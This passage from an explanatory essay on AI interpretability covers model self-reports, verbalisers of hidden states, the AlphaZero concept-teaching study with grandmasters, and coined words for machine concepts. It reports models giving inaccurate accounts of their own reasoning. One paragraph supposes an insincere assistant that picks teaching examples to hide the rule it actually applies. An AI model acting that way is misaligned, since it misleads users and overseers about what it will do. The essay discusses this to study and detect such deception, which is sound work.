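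Even this answer wasn't completely arbitrary, because "elephant" had already appeared in the readout while the model was processing the question. But nobody had planted the thought the model claimed to have noticed, so a report can reflect something in the model's internal state and still be wrong about where it came from.

Models are worse at explaining how they reached an answer. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which Lindsey's group asked a Claude model how it had added two numbers. The model described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Inside the model, however, one pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The model presumably gave an explanation it had learned from human textbooks, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings with a common theory about shopping.

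A model may also fail to mention something it could report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. A reader of the argument would have seen no sign of the conflict.

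### What each translation leaves out

Each of these methods compresses the internal state again. A 500-token description can hold at most about 8,300 bits, roughly an eighth of what a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up. The lost information may not matter, but the reconstruction score doesn't measure whether it does. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. In the J-space experiments, less than a tenth of a concept's variation determined nearly everything the model reported about it, so a description could in principle miss that part entirely and still score above 0.9.

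A better check is to put the reconstructed state back into the model and see whether it behaves as before. If it does, the description preserved whatever mattered for that behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar with their edited couplet, replacing the model's original state with the one rebuilt from the description about a mouse. Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, then consistently rhymed with "mouse", but Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. For Opus 4.6, the description may have omitted something important, or the plan may also have been stored in other layers or tokens.

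Researchers could test for invention by giving the model facts that the verbaliser can't guess, such as the pairs of made-up words that Cheng and colleagues used to test latent communication. If the verbaliser's descriptions contained the right pairs, that information must have come from the hidden states. A missing pair would reveal a blind spot, and a wrong pair would reveal invention.

Neither check shows whether a person understands the model better. To test that, researchers could use the standard in "Translating Neuralese" and measure what readers believe. In the folder example, one group of users would read only the assistant's ordinary message about its plan. A second group would also read a description of its hidden states, and a third would read the message and a description from someone else's folder. Everyone would estimate how likely the assistant was to delete each draft, and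 the assistant would then carry out its plan on a copy of the folder. If the second group predicted the deletions best, the descriptions would have reduced misunderstanding. The test should include plans that depend on a concept people have no word for, because a translation of such a plan can fail even when the verbaliser has made nothing up.

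## Experiments that teach people concepts found inside AI models

When an AI model relies on a concept that a person lacks, the person has to learn it, even with a faster connection and an accurate translation. Researchers have tried teaching such concepts to four world chess champions, who probably learned some of them. Others have coined new words that people and models could share, or proposed that models teach people in conversation.

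### Finding chess ideas that people don't have

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, recovered many human chess concepts from the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

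Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. Their method, which they first released in 2023, works like this:

1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They saved the network's hidden states along the line of play that the search preferred and along lines it rejected.
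2. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the space of hidden states. If *z⁺ₜ* and *z⁻ₜ* are the hidden states after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines, then *v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ* at every step. In other words, the preferred line never contains less of the concept. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Many directions meet this condition, so the method looks for one in which most of the numbers are zero.
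3. They checked whether each concept was teachable. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether each concept was new. They tried to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, then from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

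Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidate concepts would pass every step. The last step shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it can't prove that no grandmaster has ever had the idea.

### Four grandmasters before and after

The researchers turned each surviving concept into chess puzzles in which the best plan depends on that concept. Each of the four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, received three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first tried the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

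| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but its own counts give 9.)

The players' combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. They solved more puzzles on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same number on 3 and fewer on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the counts imply at least 0.3. The gain probably still isn't just luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

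A more serious problem is the lack of a control group. The players may have learned only that the right answer would look wrong, and so stopped choosing natural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. That is plausible, but a control group would have been a better answer. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared it with one trained on random positions, which improved much less. Similarly, a second group of grandmasters could have studied equally surprising puzzles about other concepts before taking the same final test, the human equivalent of sending an AI model a message from the wrong question.

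The study shows that champions became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but it is less clear that they learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary".

### What the players could put into words

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later and still come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing.

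The players could explain individual plans after seeing them. In another puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster described which squares AlphaZero's queen move protected and which pawn advance it prepared, and called that advance "not natural". Other comments, such as "very nice idea which is hard to spot", were less specific.

Saying what the puzzles had in common was much harder. Schut and colleagues concede that the connection between the bishop puzzle and the queen puzzle may not be immediately clear. They describe another concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any label would oversimplify it. Yet the grandmaster who studied the concept behind the bishop and queen moves solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that someone can begin to use a concept that nobody can yet state. Worked examples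 may therefore teach concepts that a verbaliser could not put into words.

### New words for people and machines

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines lack. Familiar words can hide differences between human and machine concepts. If an assistant's idea of "tidy" is closer to "few files", users who see it called "tidy" may assume it matches their own idea. A new word would make it clear to them that the two ideas may differ.

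Some object that people could describe any machine concept in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but a long description is awkward to use. People who had to define a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats. Others object that better models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts. Both predictions could be right, because a model might learn every human concept and still have others of its own.

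To teach a model a new word, engineers use the fact that it stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. They proceed as follows:

1. They add a new token *w* and give it the embedding of an unrelated word as a starting point.
2. They write requests *x* that contain the new word, such as "Give me a *w* answer". They pair each with an answer *y⁺* that shows the concept and an answer *y⁻* that doesn't.
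3. They adjust the new embedding *E_w*, and nothing else, so that the model favours *y⁺* over *y⁻*: minimise over *E_w* the average of *L(x, y⁺, y⁻)*, where the loss *L* falls as that preference grows.

Because everything else stays fixed, the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

In an early test, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma, an open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9. It kept guessing 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. A new word for varied answers made the guesses much more diverse.

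They also trained a word for the kind of answer Gemma rates as good, using answers it had rated highest and lowest. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, but a request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe produced a refusal. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma rated lowest, and a person could learn this about the model from the word.

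### Asking a model what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on more concepts, using about 2,100 training examples for each of seven simple ones. They then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. For a word that produced wrong answers, Gemma's answer mentioned "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

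A fluent definition could be made up, so the researchers replaced the new word in a request with each explanation and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
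| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long explanations worked almost as well as the words themselves, which is surprisingly good for a small model like Gemma describing its own behaviour. But a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the explanations by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word. Gemini may have picked up some of the behaviour from the style of those answers as well as their content.

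An explanation that works on a model may not help a person, so testing it on the model isn't enough. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack". Hewitt and colleagues then prompted it with "Give me a lack answer", and its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. A person told that the word means "lack" would learn nothing useful, and the researchers call such a word a "machine-only synonym".

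The researchers also taught Gemma a new word for a concept that has no ordinary name, an answer to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. Even a person who knew the definition couldn't easily recognise such an answer.

New words may be more immediately useful for teaching human concepts to AI. The owner of the shared folder could train a word for their own sense of "tidy" from pairs of arrangements they had accepted and rejected. A colleague who means something different by "tidy" might need a different word. This would reduce concept mismatch without an implant, but few people would want to supply 2,100 examples.

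### Teaching in conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that a language model could do the teaching. In "agentic interpretability", the model keeps track of what a person knows and uses this over several turns to help them understand the model. They give hypothetical examples but report no experiment. In one example, a chess tutor notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quieter positions. It introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles at the right level and answers questions.

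An assistant could do something similar with the folder. Suppose it archives drafts it classifies as "stale", meaning that no other document refers to them, but the user thinks the word means "old". The assistant could show the user an old draft that isn't stale and a new one that is, then ask them to classify a few more. Kim and colleagues propose measuring this kind of understanding by how well a person predicts how the model will classify new examples.

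The method relies on a cooperative teacher. An insincere assistant could choose examples that fit a harmless rule while applying a different rule to the drafts it didn't show. The user would pass every quiz the assistant set and still be wrong about what it would do. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation can miss deceptive behaviour, and think direct inspection of a model's internals may be better when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two, by altering a model's internal states while it explains itself and looking for contradictions. A simpler precaution is to have someone else choose the test cases. The researchers did this in the chess study, where players can also check a plan by playing it out.

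Even a model that teaches honestly may be mistaken, since models often can't correctly explain their own behavior. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the results depend on how the conversation goes, which makes them hard to reproduce or compare with other methods. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that other people can check, but the summary could repeat the model's errors.

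### Practice and instant transfer

Learning from examples is slow. If a grandmaster spent 15 minutes on each of AlphaZero's solutions, studying the four for one concept would take an hour, and the tests before and after would take another two. The players, who were already among the best in the world, improved by an average of less than one puzzle out of four. Schut and colleagues chose champions because a beginner would first have to learn a great deal of ordinary chess, and they think more time might have produced deeper insights.

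Sending the concept as data would be much faster. A direction in the AlphaZero layer with the most artificial neurons consists of 16,384 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 262,000 bits, which an ordinary internet connection can send in a fraction of a second. But the direction is meaningful only in relation to the rest of AlphaZero's network. Schut and colleagues taught even the early version of AlphaZero by training it on examples, which changed its connections. To give a person the concept instantly, a device would presumably have to change the right connections between their neurons, which current brain stimulation can't do.

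Copies of one language model come closer to instant transfer. Once engineers have trained an embedding for a new word, they can add it to every other copy, whereas each person has to learn the concept separately. Learning a concept is worth the effort if a person will use it often, as a chess player might. For a folder that someone tidies once a year, the assistant can describe the files as "drafts that no other document refers to".
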